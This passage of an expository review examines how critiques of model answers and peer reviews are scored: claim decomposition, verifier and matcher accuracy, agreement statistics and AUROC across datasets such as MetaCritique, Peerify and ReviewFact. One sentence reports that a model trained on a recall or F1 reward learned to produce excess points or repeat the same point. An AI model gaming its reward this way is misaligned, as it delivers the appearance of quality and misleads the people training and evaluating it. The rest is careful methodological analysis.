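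In one question, Kevin is more physically versatile than Nick because one of them is an injured athlete in bed, and the model must identify which one. The model answered "Kevin", although it named Nick as the injured one in its explanation. Vicuna-33B, an open model of the time, wrote a critique that called the answer correct and requested a clearer justification. GPT-4 split the critique into seven claims and accepted five, including the undisputed claim that Nick is injured. This gave the critique a precision of 0.71, even though it was wrong on the main point, whether the answer was correct. GPT-4 also credited it with two of the five reference points. One was that the model should interpret the question correctly before answering, which is a generous match for a critique that judged the answer correct. The critique's F1 is 20/39, or 0.51 (the paper's figure prints 10/39).

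### GPT-4's accuracy on single claims

Another student, who had not worked on the gold labels, judged 100 randomly chosen claims for comparison. The last column below follows from the gold labels and shows the accuracy of always giving the more common answer:

| Judgment | Items | GPT-4 | Separate student | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the claim correct? Human critiques | 331 | 89.1% | 90% | 87.6% |
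| Is the claim correct? Model critiques | 1,620 | 88.0% | 86% | 71.9% |
| Is the point covered? Human critiques | 702 | 85.5% | 86% | 51.3% |
| Is the point covered? Model critiques | 1,404 | 86.8% | 85% | 53.3% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was about as accurate as a person. The table supports this for three of the four tasks, to within the margin of error of roughly seven points for a sample of 100 claims. The evidence is much weaker in the first row, which covers claims in human critiques. GPT-4 made 36 errors there, and accepting every claim would have produced 41. If half of GPT-4's errors were wrong acceptances, it accepted 18 of the 41 incorrect claims.

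The separate student's 90% in that row is less impressive than it looks, for the same reason. If the student's acceptance rate was close to that of the gold labels, Cohen's kappa is only about 0.54, compared with about 0.7 for the coverage judgments. People make few factual mistakes in their critiques, so this sample contains too few errors to test a verifier well.

### Two scores computed from the same lists

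MetaCritique's F1 scores, computed from GPT-4's verdicts, correlated with the gold F1 scores at 0.84 for human critiques and 0.89 for model critiques. When GPT-4 instead gave each critique a single overall rating from 1 to 7, the correlations were only 0.51 and 0.39. When weaker open models did the checking and matching, MetaCritique's correlations were still 0.73 and 0.71.

This comparison favours MetaCritique because the gold score is also an F1 score, computed from the same claims and reference list. The students' labels include no judgment of a critique as a whole. The overall rating measures something different, so its lower correlation doesn't show that it is a worse guide to a critique's quality.

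Because the students and GPT-4 judge the same lists, their agreement also can't reveal errors in those lists. If GPT-4 had dropped the one false claim when splitting the tea critique, its verdicts and the students' labels would both give an incorrect precision of 1.0. If GPT-4's reference critique had omitted points D and E, both would give a recall of 3/3 instead of 3/5. The students' labels can validate the verifier and the matcher, but not the decomposer or the reference list.

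The reference list matters most for human critiques. Recall alone correlates with their gold F1 at 0.84, as strongly as the full F1 score does, while precision alone correlates at only 0.36. Sun and colleagues suggest that human critiques have precision scores too similar to tell them apart. Their ranking therefore depends mainly on how much of GPT-4's critique each one covers.

One experiment tested the F1 score with evidence that didn't come from the lists. GPT-4 revised the flawed answers using each of the two model critiques, and people compared the revised versions. They tended to prefer revisions based on the critique with the higher F1, so the score seems to capture something useful. However, GPT-4 may also have revised more effectively when a critique resembled its own.

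### Ratings of the splits instead of counts of errors

Two students rated GPT-4's splits on a seven-point scale. The averages were 6.72 for human critiques, 6.57 for model critiques and 6.79 for reference critiques. These ratings are high, but they don't give an error rate. An average of 6.57 could mean that 43% of the ratings were 6 and the rest 7, or that 7% were 1 and the rest 7. The averages also don't separate dropped content from hallucinated subclaims, and the students could easily have overlooked dropped content.

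Some of the loss was deliberate, since the prompt limited extraction to "check-worthy" claims and its worked examples left other content out. In one example, the critic names two faults and calls the answer otherwise adequate, but the list contains only the two faults. In another, the critic places a logical error in the answer's first bullet point, and the extracted claim omits the location. If a critic misjudges an answer's overall quality or gives the wrong location for an error, that mistake may therefore not reach the verifier.

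The students rated the reference answers 6.51 on average, on a scale where 7 means perfect and 6 means very good with some flaws. They may therefore have noted a flaw in up to half of their ratings. Such flaws can affect both sets of labels because GPT-4 and the students used the same reference answers. GPT-4 relied on these answers, since its accuracy on claims from model critiques fell from 88.0% to 81.5% without a separately written one.

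### Did people miss more than GPT-3.5?

Sun and colleagues also used the automatic scores to rank critics. The human critics had the highest precision, at 83.2, but their recall was 60.7, compared with 64.3 for GPT-3.5 and 66.8 and 70.7 for two open models trained to write critiques. The gold scores show a similar gap, with human critiques covering 48.7% of the reference points and model critiques 53.3%. The researchers interpret this to mean that people miss more key information, possibly because their critiques are shorter.

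Length is a plausible explanation, since model critiques averaged 8.1 claims and human critiques 3.3. But according to the students' labels, model critiques covered only 9% more reference points on average (3.7 versus 3.4).

The reference list may also favour critiques written in a model's style. GPT-4 wrote the reference critiques, and GPT-3.5 wrote its critiques from the same prompt, which asks for both critical comments and helpful suggestions. In the Kevin example, three of the five reference points are that the answer is wrong, that the model misunderstood the question, and that it should interpret questions correctly before answering. A person might reasonably make only the first point and lose credit for the other two.

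People may also have found real faults that GPT-4 overlooked. These count towards precision but can't raise recall, because they aren't on the reference list.

GPT-4's matching can't fully explain the gap between people and models, since the gap remained when the students did the matching, although that comparison pools eight models and doesn't isolate GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may still have been too lenient. Human critiques have an average recall of 51.0 with the students' labels and 60.7 with GPT-4's. If both figures describe the same 100 critiques, most of GPT-4's matching errors were false matches.

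The choice of reference list could account for a gap as small as 3.6 points. To test this, people could judge which of GPT-4's reference points are real faults, then add any valid human criticisms the list is missing. Until then, the result mainly shows that GPT-3.5's critiques resembled GPT-4's slightly more than human critiques did.

### Counsel: judging only the faults that models flagged

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), a more recent dataset, avoids the problem of a model-written reference list by not using a reference list. Model judges looked for errors in agents' work on retail customer service and data analysis. At each step, a judge saw the run up to that point, wrote a short critique and decided whether the step contained an error. Three experienced data scientists then read the full runs and labelled each flagged step. They could say that the critique was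 "spot on", that it had the right location but poor reasoning, or that the judge should not have flagged the step.

The published counts, pooled over both kinds of task, give these shares:

| Judge | Flagged steps | Spot on | Right location, poor reasoning | Should not have flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
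| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Pisupati and colleagues report that the strongest judge agreed with people about 88% of the time on location and 65% on reasoning. Agreement calculated from the pooled counts is a little lower, at 87% on location and 60% on reasoning for Qwen3, and 84% and 58% for GPT-OSS-120B with high effort. The reported figures are closest to Qwen3's results for one agent on the customer-service tasks.

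The three annotators agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 on the 15 runs they all labelled. Each of the other runs had a single annotator. Assessing a specific accusation about a specific step probably helped them agree, though reading the accusation first may also have persuaded them in borderline cases. Some of their disagreements with the judges arose because only the annotators could see how the run continued, and because the judges were instructed to flag any inefficiency.

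These labels measure the precision of the judges' critiques, and Pisupati and colleagues state that the labels don't measure recall. Annotators labelled only flagged steps, and the dataset leaves out runs in which no judge flagged anything. If the agents attempted every available task, that excludes 55 of 280 runs.

The counts still set an upper limit on Qwen3's recall, because all three judges examined the same runs. GPT-OSS-120B with high effort correctly identified and explained errors in 250 steps, and Qwen3 did so in 148. At least 250 steps therefore contained a real error, and Qwen3 correctly explained at most 59% of them. Qwen3 is slightly more precise, but GPT-OSS-120B is the better choice for catching as many errors as possible. The data give no lower limit on recall, since all three judges may have missed the same errors. The annotators already spent 20 to 30 minutes reading each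 run, so asking them to record any unflagged errors they noticed would have provided some evidence with little extra work.

### A matcher looking for one planted flaw

Matching is easier to test when researchers know exactly what the critic should find. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave models short statistical claims to review, some with a planted flaw. One claim reported a 75% retention rate among 2,400 accounts with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. For that many accounts, the interval should be about 73.3% to 76.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then decided whether each review identified the specific flaw or only raised other concerns, which amounts to checking it against a reference list with a single human-written point.

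One of the authors labelled 100 of the reviews without seeing Sonnet's verdicts:

| | Author: found the flaw | Author: other concerns only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet: found the flaw | 39 | 0 |
| Sonnet: other concerns only | 5 | 56 |

Sonnet and the author agreed on 95 of 100 reviews, with a kappa of 0.90. In the other five, the author thought the review had found the flaw and Sonnet did not. Sonnet therefore recognized 39 of the 44 detections that the author labeled correct, or 89%. Because Sonnet was stricter, Pradhan and Goley treat their measured detection rates as lower bounds.

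The kappa probably overstates how well Sonnet handled the difficult cases. The sample covered six versions of the claims, three of which had no planted flaw. If the versions are equally represented, about 50 reviews had no flaw to find, and both raters could only answer "other concerns". That leaves about 50 reviews of flawed claims, with five disagreements and a kappa of about 0.65. The published detection rates fit this estimate, since they imply that Sonnet would credit about 41 of those 50 reviews, close to the actual 39. On this estimate, the evidence that Sonnet doesn't give undeserved credit comes from only about six reviews of flawed claims.

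The strict definition of a match mattered because all six models tested criticized every valid claim they reviewed. If the matcher had counted any objection as a detection, these models would have had perfect recall.

Agreement was lower for less exact judgments. In a second check on 100 other texts, Claude Haiku 4.5 and an author judged whether a model's written reasoning questioned a source's claim. They agreed on 81%, with a kappa of 0.46. Haiku alone found doubt in eight texts, and the author alone found it in 11. Matching many critique points, such as "the conclusion goes too far", is more like this task than like recognizing an impossible confidence interval, so the 95% figure shouldn't be taken as typical of matchers.

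### Newer studies with human-written points

Some newer studies score critiques against points written by people. They concern generative reward models, which developers use to train other models. A generative reward model compares two answers, writes a critique and chooses the better answer. For *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had annotators write separate reasons for preferring one piece of creative writing to another. Three people annotated each of 350 examples, and the researchers kept the 207 on which the annotators agreed. The tested models also listed their reasons separately, so neither set of reasons needed a decomposer. Each model reason could match only one human reason, so a vague complaint could not match several.

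This removes two of the main weaknesses of MetaCritique, but the matcher has still not been tested against human judgments. The researchers compared scores from two language-model matchers and found them nearly identical, typically 0.006 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, but both matchers could still be too lenient or too strict. Dropping 41% of the examples also leaves the clearest cases, so the results may not apply to writing that people disagree about.

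For a larger test set, the same group had GPT-5 split existing human critiques into points and remove generic subjective statements. They inspected 93 of these splits and judged them faithful. The models ranked similarly on the two sets (rank correlation 0.85), which is some evidence that GPT-5's splitting did not determine the ranking.

Another way to avoid shared lists is to have humans judge the whole critique separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, labelled 49 model critiques as correct or incorrect and tested ways of predicting the label. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 36 of the 49 labels correctly when it judged the critiques directly, and 45 when it instead extracted the core points from the model's critique and a human one and compared them. GPT-5-mini improved from 24 to 42.

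These are large gains, and unlike MetaCritique's gold scores, the labels don't depend on any list of points. But the sample is small, and if most of the labels are the same, a model could score well by giving the same verdict every time. GPT-4o-mini was right about 13 critiques when judging directly and 36 when comparing core points. Those numbers add up to 49, as they would if it had accepted every critique under one method and rejected every critique under the other. In that case, always giving the more common verdict would match Gemini's direct score of 36.

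A human critique is also an incomplete standard for precision. When precision means the share of the model's points that also appear in the human critique, a valid point that the person didn't mention counts as an error. Recall alone doesn't penalize extra points. When recall was the training reward, the model learned to produce far too many points, and its benchmark results got worse. With F1 as the reward, it eventually learned to repeat the same point.

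*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026), the most recent of these studies, measures F1 agreement between model critiques and human ones, again with a model, GPT-5.5, as the judge. For a Gemma model, the method scored 19.4 out of 100, up from 15.0 without its reward for covering key points. These scores are low even though they include only cases in which the model chose the answer that people preferred. The extraction and matching have no human labels, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall comes from bad critiques, strict matching, or valid points that the human critic didn't mention. The method has some outside support from a separate test, in which other models revised answers more successfully with critiques from a Qwen model trained this way than with critiques from versions trained by competing methods. The test included mathematics and programming problems.

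In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), people split human peer reviews into criticisms by hand, and scientists rated each one. No study yet appears to have had people split model-written critiques, match the claims to a human-written reference list, and compare the resulting F1 with the automatic score.

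## Claims in peer reviews judged by experts, authors and models

Much human labelling of critiques concerns scientific peer reviews. Some journals and conferences publish reviews with the papers and the authors' replies, so researchers can ask experts whether each criticism is right and see whether the authors conceded it. But review comments are hard to split into separate claims and to check.

Reviewers often imply a claim instead of stating it. In *PremiseCheck*, Song, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a reviewer who asks whether a paper's authors tested other models. The question presupposes that the paper reports no such tests, which a verifier has to check.

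Comments also mix facts with judgments. One reviewer in the data complained that a paper's reproducibility was limited because its authors had tested only Gopher, a language model that isn't public. Whether the reproducibility is "limited" is partly a matter of opinion, but the reason is a factual claim, which is false because the paper mentions results with a public model in Section 5.6 and reports them in an appendix.

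The evidence needed to check a reviewer's claim can be anywhere in a long paper. In the natural language processing (NLP) reviews that Song and colleagues studied, the median comment has 17 words and the median paper has about 8,500 tokens (words or parts of words). In 145 of the 308 factual errors in those reviews, the reviewer claimed that the paper lacked something it contained. Confirming a claim of this kind requires checking the whole paper, although one sentence in an appendix can be enough to refute it.

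### How often experts agree

Du, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Assist NLP Researchers*, built the ReviewCritique dataset by having NLP researchers mark the deficient parts of reviews. A segment could be deficient because it contained a factual error or just because it was too subjective. According to *AAAR-1.0* (2024), which reuses the data, more than 40 experts labelled 11,376 segments, each about a sentence long, from 380 human reviews of 100 papers. Two people labelled each paper's reviews independently after reading the paper and the authors' replies, and a more senior researcher settled their disagreements.

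Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewScore*, asked whether points in peer reviews are "misinformed". A weakness is misinformed if it is incorrect or rests on a false premise about the paper, and a question is misinformed if the paper already answers it. Fifteen graduate students spent 244 hours judging 657 points from reviews of 40 machine learning papers, with three students on each point. They found that 15.2% of the weaknesses and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed.

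PeerReview Bench, the dataset behind *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, has the most specialized judges. Its 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, and each scientist worked on papers in their own subfield. The criticisms came from the published human reviews and from three AI reviewers. The scientists decided whether each criticism was correct and, if so, how significant and well supported it was.

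Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *CLAIMCHECK*, took 168 criticisms from 60 reviews of rejected conference papers and searched the papers for the claims each criticism disputed. They found at least one such claim for 120 of the criticisms.

Experts often disagreed about whether a criticism was right:

| Dataset | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| ReviewScore | How factual a point or premise is, from 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha: median 0.49 across five groups, highest 0.66 |
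| PeerReview Bench | Whether a criticism is correct | 85.8%, Cohen's kappa 0.28 |
| CLAIMCHECK (pilot) | Whether a criticism is well founded, from 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha 0.13 or 0.18 |

Two scientists judged 908 of the criticisms in PeerReview Bench and agreed on 85.8% of them, but mostly on criticisms they considered correct. Both called 743 correct and 36 incorrect, and they disagreed about the other 129. When one scientist called a criticism incorrect, the other agreed only 36% of the time. If we treated one scientist as a verifier and the other's labels as gold, the verifier's sensitivity would be about 0.92 but its specificity only about 0.36.

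The paper attributes the low kappa to a well-known paradox, in which kappa can be low despite high agreement when most labels are the same. It prefers Gwet's AC1, which is 0.82. With 89% of the labels "correct", the agreement expected by chance is 80% under kappa but 20% under AC1. AC1 is a fair summary of how often two scientists give the same label, but the kappa of 0.28 is a better guide to whether a label of "incorrect" can be trusted.

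Averages over many criticisms are more dependable than single labels. The scientists judged 92.3% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 79.1% from the worst, 86.2% from GPT-5.2, 83.7% from Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% from Gemini 3.0 Pro (newer models have since replaced all three). The comparison with the best reviewer is somewhat unfair to the models because the same scientist judged a paper's comments and then picked its best reviewer, so a reviewer could be picked partly because of a few lenient judgments.

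In the CLAIMCHECK pilot, five annotators worked on the same five reviews. They agreed little on which claims a criticism disputes (F1 of 0.285 between their choices), although they were mostly choosing from the same list. They also agreed little on whether a criticism is well founded and how subjective it is, with alphas of 0.13 and 0.18. The paper's text and table assign these two values in opposite order. They agreed much more on whether a criticism concerns novelty (alpha of 0.78). Only one person labelled each item in the main dataset, so the labels don't show where a second expert would disagree.

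### Does judging single premises raise agreement?

A weakness can rest on one true premise and one false one, so people may disagree about the whole even if they agree about the parts. Ryu and colleagues therefore had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite each reasoned weakness as premises and a conclusion. The model translated these into logical formulas, and a solver program checked whether the premises implied the conclusion. The model then checked whether the result was faithful to what the reviewer wrote. If either check failed, it tried again, up to ten times. The students rated the results' faithfulness 4.5 out of 5 on average, and they judged the premises only where that rating was at least 4.

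Requiring a valid argument forces the decomposer to add premises that the reviewer never wrote. Suppose a reviewer writes, "The authors used only one dataset, so their conclusion goes too far." To make this argument valid, the decomposer has to add a premise such as "Results from one dataset don't generalize." The reviewer may have meant something weaker, and a single false premise makes the whole weakness count as misinformed.

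Models agreed with the students much more when both judged premises. The F1 scores for finding misinformed weaknesses were:

| Model | Whole weakness | Premises combined |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

But the gold labels also change between the two columns. Song and colleagues later converted the students' ratings into error labels, which marked 16 of 296 comments as errors based on the overall ratings and 46 of 216 based on the lowest premise ratings. F1 tends to be higher when errors are more common. A checker that flagged everything would score about 0.10 with the overall ratings and 0.35 with the premise ratings, so much of the gain in the table could come from the change in labels. Some of the gain is probably real, since Gemini's weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for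 graded ratings, also rose from 0.12 to 0.40.

Ryu and colleagues also tried showing Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' replies. Its F1 on reasoned weaknesses rose from 0.40 to 0.49, but its results on questions didn't improve. The researchers suggest that replies give the model useful cues about premises. However, the students could read the same replies while labelling, so the model may have agreed with them more simply because it now had the authors' side too.

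### Peerify's missing claims

*Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, September 2026) used authors' replies as a source of labels. Its benchmark contains 800 claims from conference reviews of 84 papers. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, split the reviews into claims. *CoCoReviewBench*, another recent benchmark, also uses discussions between authors and reviewers, in its case to filter out unreliable reviews.

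To choose a decomposer, they compared each model's claims with a reference list, and GPT-5-mini decided whether two claims said the same thing. Of Qwen's claims, 88.9% matched a reference claim, but they covered only 58.7% of the list. Two larger models were better in both respects:

| Decomposer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.889 | 0.587 |
| Gemma | 0.868 | 0.762 |
| o4-mini | 0.990 | 0.817 |
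| GPT-5-mini | 0.994 | 0.849 |

The appendix gives two different models as the writer of the reference list, o4-mini in one passage and GPT-5-mini in the caption of a results table. Whichever model wrote the list had an advantage in this comparison.

Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues chose Qwen because it is free to run and easy for others to reproduce. They argue that missed claims only reduce coverage, whereas badly formed claims corrupt the results, but missed claims also distort the results unless they are lost at random. Qwen's claims were not especially well formed, since a model judge gave them 0.45 out of 1 for making a single assertion each and 0.52 for being clear without context. The appendix describes a faithfulness check, but the results include a fluency score instead, so the rate of hallucinated subclaims is unknown.

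A person rechecked 150 of GPT-5-mini's matching decisions and agreed with 134 of them (89.3%). This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the pairs matched. GPT-5-mini found a match for 87% to 89% of the claims from the three open decomposers in the sample. If the sampled pairs had the same mix, someone who answered "same" every time would have agreed with the model almost as often.

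PeerReview Bench includes a more informative test of a matcher. GPT-5.4 decided whether two review comments criticize the same thing for the same reason, and against human labels for 164 pairs, its sensitivity was 0.87 and its specificity 0.97. Two human reviewers' comments overlap only about 3% of the time, so even at these error rates about half of the pairs that GPT-5.4 matches would be false matches. The paper applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, but the specificity comes from only 94 non-matching pairs, three of which GPT-5.4 got wrong. The paper estimates that comments by human and AI reviewers overlap 5.1% of the time, with an interval from 0.3% to 9.0%.

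### Labels from authors' replies and from the manuscript

Each of Peerify's 800 claims has two labels. For one, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the discussion between authors and reviewers and inferred whether the authors accepted the claim. For the other, the same two models read the manuscript and judged whether it supports the claim. Whenever the models disagreed, a person chose the final label. The results were:

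| Label | From the authors' replies | From the manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 217 | 207 |
| Partially supported | 310 | 93 |
| Not supported | 189 | 141 |
| Not determined | 84 | 359 |

The two labels agreed on 175 claims, or 21.9%. If the labels in each column were shuffled at random, they would still agree on about 20.4%, so Cohen's kappa is

$$\kappa = \frac{0.219 - 0.204}{1 - 0.204} \approx 0.02$$

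The authors' replies therefore barely predict the manuscript-based label. Chance alone would produce about 163 matches between the two labels, so most of the 175 observed matches could be coincidences. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues release these 175 claims as a "high-agreement" set, reasoning that a claim must be clear if two separate kinds of evidence lead to the same label.

One explanation is that the labels measure different things. Authors may concede a point to win over a reviewer, or dispute a fair one to defend their paper. They can also draw on knowledge that isn't in the manuscript. Vague claims and claims about other work can't be settled from the manuscript alone, and 45% of the claims were undetermined when checked against it.

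### What does the 90.3% agreement measure?

*Peerify*'s abstract reports that automated labels agreed with a human consensus on 90.3% of 300 audited claims, with a kappa of 0.87. Two annotators labelled these claims independently and almost always agreed (kappa 0.96).

A person had already settled every claim on which the two models disagreed, which was 320 of the 800 reply-based labels (40%), so the audited labels were not purely automatic. GPT-5-mini's answer matched the final label on 638 claims (80%), and Claude Sonnet 4.6's matched on 616 (77%). These figures are generous because any answer the two models agreed on counts as correct.

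It is also unclear which labels people audited. The caption of the audit table names the manuscript-based ones, but its totals don't fit them:

| Label | Audited labels | Reply-based labels, scaled to 300 | Manuscript-based labels, scaled to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 69 | 81 | 78 |
| Partially supported | 117 | 116 | 35 |
| Not supported | 76 | 71 | 53 |
| Not determined | 38 | 32 | 135 |

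The audited set contains 117 "partially supported" labels, but only 93 of all 800 claims have that label in the manuscript-based version, so the caption must be wrong unless the published totals are. The audited labels are almost certainly the reply-based ones, because the main text also describes the 300 claims as a sample of the reply-based set.

If so, the audit supports the reply-based labels and casts doubt on the manuscript-based ones. The human labels differ from the reply-based labels on 9.7% of claims, and the reply-based labels match the manuscript-based ones on only 21.9%. If the 300 claims are typical of the 800, the human and manuscript-based labels can agree on at most about 32% of claims. Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that both the reply-based and manuscript-based labels are reliable.

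The best of five verifier models, given the whole paper, matched the human labels on 37.7% of claims, while always answering "partially supported" would match 35.7%. On the full reply-based set, the best verifier reached 32.4%, below the 38.8% for that same constant answer. Giving the verifiers the whole paper instead of retrieved passages hardly helped, and Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues take this as evidence that the models reason poorly. A simpler explanation is that a model can't predict how a paper's authors answered a reviewer by reasoning about the manuscript.

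A cleaner test used 500 claims that came from the papers themselves and were therefore true. With retrieved passages, the verifiers labelled 74% to 90% of them "supported". The researchers read 150 of the errors. In 83, the verifier had the right passage but withheld full support because of a small detail, such as an exact count. In 54, the search had not found the passage, and in the other 13 the output was malformed. These verifiers tended to be too strict, but the test included no false claims, so it couldn't measure how often they are too lenient.

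### ReviewFact and AUROC

Song and colleagues published ReviewFact in October 2026 along with a checker called PremiseCheck. ReviewFact uses expert labels instead of authors' replies. Throughout, it defines a factual error in a comment as a claim about the reviewed paper that the paper doesn't support, and it doesn't count errors of judgment.

| Field | Source of the labels | Comments | Factual errors |
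|---|---|---|---|
| NLP | ReviewCritique | 6,466 | 308 (4.8%) |
| Machine learning | ReviewScore | 216 | 46 (21%) |
| Natural science | PeerReview Bench | 2,585 | 65 (2.5%) |

The scientists behind PeerReview Bench had written reasons for rejecting 178 of the criticisms. To separate factual errors from errors of judgment, GPT-5.5 read these reasons and classed 65 of the errors as factual, 92 as errors of judgment and 21 as unclear. Two of the researchers did the same without seeing its answers. Their kappa was 0.70 with each other, and 0.76 and 0.77 with GPT-5.5. So about a third of the criticisms that experts rejected with a reason had misstated the paper.

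PremiseCheck gives each comment a score for how likely it is to be correct. To measure how well such scores separate errors from correct comments, Song and colleagues use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a lower score than a randomly chosen correct comment:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr\left[s(\text{error}) < s(\text{correct})\right]$$

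AUROC is the share of pairs of an error and a correct comment in which the error has the lower score, with ties counted as half. Suppose that two errors score 0.2 and 0.6 and three correct comments score 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The error has the lower score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 83 on the paper's scale of 0 to 100. Random scores give 50. When errors are rare, a checker can get high raw agreement by accepting everything, but this doesn't raise its AUROC.

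### Good on premises, weak on whole comments

In PremiseCheck, GPT-5.5 first rewrites a comment as up to six premises without seeing the paper. Jev then decides whether each premise is about the paper or about general knowledge, and checks it. Jev is a cheap "decision model" that outputs the probability that a statement holds for a text. The comment gets the score of its weakest premise.

Verifiers did fairly well on explicit premises. On a set of 452 premises, 33 of which were false, Jev reached an AUROC of 84 and GPT-5.5 reached 81. The premises come from ReviewScore, where a model wrote them and people rated them, although Song and colleagues describe them as written out by people. The result therefore shows how well verifiers judge single explicit statements, but probably not how much better people are than models at splitting comments.

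On whole NLP comments, AUROC was far lower:

| Verifier | Judging the whole comment | Judging premises from GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53.7 | 62.4 |
| Jev | 49.9 | 63.0 |
| Kev-27B | 54.3 | 63.0 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 59.5 | 54.0 |

The change of field may explain part of the drop from 81 to 63. GPT-5.5 scored 67 on whole machine learning comments, which come from the same source as the premises.

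Splitting made the weaker decision models as good as GPT-5.5, at half the cost of having GPT-5.5 read the paper for every comment, but it didn't help GPT-5.5. Four quite different verifiers all scored 62 or 63 on the same premises, which suggests that the premises, the labels or the rule for combining scores limit the results, rather than the verifier.

The wording of the splitting instructions also affected the score. On the machine learning reviews, a prompt that limited the decomposer to what the reviewer asserted or directly presupposed scored 68.7, while the more permissive prompt used for NLP reviews scored 60.8. The size of the gain is uncertain because that set has only 46 errors. The higher figure may also be inflated, since the researchers had no separate data for choosing prompts.

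Which method scores higher depends on how people made the gold labels. On the machine learning reviews, PremiseCheck scores 68.7 and GPT-5.5, judging whole comments, scores 66.9 when the labels come from the students' premise ratings. With labels from the students' overall ratings of each comment, PremiseCheck scores 59.9 and GPT-5.5 scores 81.5. The overall ratings yield only 16 errors, and these include errors of judgment, so the exact size of the gap means little. But a premise-based checker seems to have an advantage when the gold labels are also premise-based.

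### Why MiniCheck failed

MiniCheck-7B was the only verifier in the table that got much worse with splitting. Song and colleagues traced this to false alarms. MiniCheck gave a probability below 0.3 to 25.5% of the premises that don't claim an omission, compared with 11.2% for Jev. Few premises are false, so most of these rejections must be mistakes.

Comments have 3.3 premises on average, and one rejected premise is enough to condemn the whole comment. If the rejections were independent, the share of comments with at least one would be

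$$1 - (1 - 0.255)^{3.3} \approx 62\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.112)^{3.3} \approx 32\%$$

for MiniCheck and Jev. The true shares are probably lower, because rejections tend to occur together and some comments have only one premise. But the calculation shows how a difference of 14 points per premise can become one of about 30 points per comment. When MiniCheck judges a comment whole, it has only one chance to raise a false alarm.

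MiniCheck can test only whether a document supports a statement, so it tends to reject general-knowledge premises, such as that a method is a standard baseline, when the paper doesn't mention them. Letting Jev handle those premises raised the AUROC by only 2.8 points, so most of the problem comes from premises about the paper itself.

The wording of the question makes a similar difference for Jev. On natural-science reviews, asking whether the paper supports a premise gave an AUROC of 63.3, and asking whether it contradicts the premise gave 67.5. On NLP reviews, eight differently worded contradiction questions raised the score from 63.1 to 67.6, while eight support questions left it unchanged. Only the support question counts a detail as wrong when the paper never mentions it.

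### Tracing 164 failures

Three annotators examined 85 false alarms and 79 misses to find out which stage had caused them. False alarms were correct comments among the lowest 10% of scores, and misses were errors that scored above the median. For the three largest groups, the causes were:

| Stage at fault | NLP false alarms (50) | Natural-science false alarms (20) | NLP misses (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
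| Splitting the comment | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| Deciding whether a premise is about the paper | 14% | 0% | 4% |
| Checking the premise | 14% | 45% | 36% |
| Combining the scores | 4% | 5% | 2% |
| Questionable or undecidable gold label | 10% | 20% | 40% |

Across all three fields, splitting caused 40 false alarms. In 21, the decomposer added a claim that the reviewer didn't make, and in 12, a premise referred to the wrong thing. For example, one reviewer was apparently describing evidence in someone else's paper, but the decomposer changed "paper" to "the paper", which made two premises false. Hallucinated subclaims are therefore a serious problem here, although they were rare in the ordinary expository prose inspected earlier. Splitting also caused 19 misses, because the decomposer dropped or weakened the false claim.

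The percentages are rough, with 95% intervals of about 44% to 71% for the 58% and about 26% to 66% for the 45%. The annotators' agreement on the stage was moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.45), and they settled 26 cases by discussion. They were supposed to name the earliest stage that explained a failure, so they blamed the split when both the split and the check were poor.

The annotators doubted the labels of 40% of the NLP misses, which affects every score on these reviews. With an AUROC of 63, about a third of the 308 comments labelled as errors should score above the median. If 40% of those have doubtful labels, that is about 40 comments, or roughly one in eight of all those labelled as errors. Removing them would raise the AUROC to about 69. That estimate is too favourable, because the annotators looked for doubtful labels only among the errors that PremiseCheck had missed. They also saw PremiseCheck's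 premises and probabilities, which may have influenced them. Still, when GPT-5.5 judged the comments whole, it also missed 12 of the 20 with doubtful labels, compared with 8 of the other 30 misses, which gives some independent support to the annotators' doubts.

### How useful the flags are

Someone who uses a checker to decide which comments to reread cares most about the lowest scores, but AUROC gives those no special weight. Among the 5% of NLP comments that PremiseCheck scored lowest, factual errors were two to three times as common as in a random sample. Since 4.8% of all the comments contain an error, roughly 10% to 14% of these flagged comments would contain one. GPT-5.5 has a similar AUROC when it judges whole comments, but the comments it flagged were barely more likely to contain errors than randomly chosen ones.

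Checking all the comments of a review together works better. For papers with at least one factual error in their reviews, the three comments PremiseCheck ranked as most suspicious included an error 40% of the time, compared with 29% for GPT-5.5.

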